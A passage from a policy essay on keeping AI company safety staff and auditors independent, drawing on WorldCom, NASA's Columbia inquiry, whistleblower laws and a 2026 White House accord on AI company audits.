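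Carlsmith also distinguished several policies that people tend to confuse. Companies could pay everyone in cash, pay only safety staff in cash while matching their colleagues' total pay, or pay safety staff less. Safety staff could also face informal pressure to turn down shares. He worried that lower pay would push good researchers who care about both safety and money into making models more powerful.

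Equal pay in cash avoids that problem at first, but it is hard to maintain. If the shares triple in value, the safety researcher ends up earning far less than the developers she works with. If the company raises her cash pay to keep up, her pay depends on the share price again. Tying part of her pay to the stock market as a whole would be a reasonable compromise, since a single release decision has little effect on the whole market.

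The fixed-fee result in the company-sale experiment suggests that paying safety staff in cash would not make them impartial, but the experiment was too small to show that cash pay would make no difference. Cash pay would remove one motive for belief drift, and staff would lose less money by objecting or resigning. It would not reduce their attachment to their colleagues or give them more power over a release.

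### A line to the board

Jonas Schuett proposed that AI companies set up an internal audit team, which he argued could identify weak risk management, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Under the internal audit profession's standards, the head of the team reports to the board, which also has a say in that person's appointment and removal. This gives a chief executive who dislikes a finding less power to punish the person who made it.

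At WorldCom, an American telecoms company, it mattered that the head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, could go to the board as well as to her boss. In 2002 she found that the company had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. She reported mainly to the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, who asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chairman of the board's audit committee instead, and the company dismissed Sullivan within weeks.

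Cooper already suspected that something was wrong, so her access to the board gave her power and made it easier to speak. Such access would help less if an auditor had come to share management's beliefs. Internal auditors at an AI company would still be employees, perhaps with shares. The limits Schuett himself listed include the friction the team adds and its dependence on members' ability to recognise bad practice.

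NASA tried a stronger form of separation after it lost the space shuttle Columbia in February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The board that investigated the accident found that NASA had gradually come to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem after it happened on earlier flights without disaster. The board also found that Rodney Rocha, an engineer who wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, wrote an angry email when managers turned the idea down but never sent it. The safety staff were in a weak position because they depended for money on the programmes they were supposed to check.

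The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request to waive them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. OpenAI, by contrast, asks its Safety Advisory Group to keep its recommendations as non-disruptive as possible.

NASA first gave this technical authority to selected senior engineers under the agency's chief engineer. Within about two years, a new administrator, Michael Griffin, replaced this arrangement with one that ran through the engineering departments of NASA's centres. The new arrangement kept technical authority separate from programme managers, but it changed the existing organization less than the board had proposed.

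In an early test of the new structure in June 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might come off again. Griffin overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could wait on the space station for rescue if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight ended safely. Unlike Rocha's email, their objection reached the person in charge and went on the record. The new structure made it easier to disagree but left the final decision with the administrator.

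An AI company could give a similar body its own budget and let it decide on any exception to the company's release rules. This would mainly increase the checkers' power. It could also slow drift a little, since people who aren't responsible for a launch date have less reason to hope the model is safe.

### Protection for people who speak up

California probably has the most specific American legal protection for AI safety staff. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish these employees for making a report if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if a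 single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even without the report.

The act protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so someone in Tomek Korbak's position could not rely on this part of the act for what he told METR, regardless of why he was dismissed. The act also requires reasonable cause to believe in a specific danger, which is a high threshold for everyday safety work. Much of a safety researcher's job consists of doubts that may fall short of it, such as thinking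 that a test was too weak to justify a release.

Federal whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report breaches of specific laws, and few federal laws say how an AI company must test its models. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers who report serious dangers even if nobody has broken a law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, also covers independent verification and whistleblower protections, but it is not law. In the European Union, the general directive on whistleblowers was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

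These laws are meant to help a checker who sees a problem but is afraid to report it, so they do nothing for one whose beliefs have drifted and who no longer sees a problem. They also usually help only after the checker has been punished, through court cases that take far longer than a model release. Even if a court finds that a dismissal was clearly illegal, the checker may not get her job back. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within, without giving Congress the notice that the law requires. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

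European privacy law protects some checkers before a dispute begins. Many organizations must appoint a data protection officer, who reports to the highest level of management. The organization may not dismiss or penalize the officer for doing the job. An AI company could go further and require its independent board committee to approve the dismissal of any senior safety employee. The committee would hear both sides before a dismissal, and neither side would have to publish confidential details. Outsiders could judge OpenAI's dismissals only from the company's general statement and the researchers' letter.

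### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies are to control and monitor their models' abilities and alignment. An internal team is to check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess them as well. An independent board committee is to receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

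The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company is to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
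| Adopt basic internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The board committee is the most useful part for a checker. If the internal team and the external auditor really report to directors who are independent of management, the team and auditor gain some of the power that Schuett wanted for internal audit, and managers will find it harder to suppress their findings. This will probably have little effect on what the checkers believe, because the internal team will be employees and the company will hire the auditor.

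The accord calls for an independent auditor but doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also leaves open who is qualified to do the work and how to handle conflicts of interest. The White House statement in December set dates for hiring "an external auditor", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and press accounts of the statement mention no test of independence. One company could keep the promise by hiring a demanding evaluator, and another by hiring a firm that had helped design the controls it was assessing.

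Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments, so stricter rules could bring it business. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, clear methods and independent review of the auditors' work. These requests are sensible, but none would change who chooses and pays the auditor. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from rivals who undercut them. Careful auditors in Gujarat faced such rivals before the experiment, when plants could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the readings.

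Companies can define auditor independence before the government does. Anthropic already has rules on its outside reviewers' ties to the company, and the AI Evaluator Forum has set minimum conditions. But unless the accord's signatories agree on a common standard, each company can choose both its auditor and the test of that auditor's independence. Gujarat's old system gave plants less freedom, since it required certified auditors and set a three-year limit, yet more than a quarter of audits were still false.
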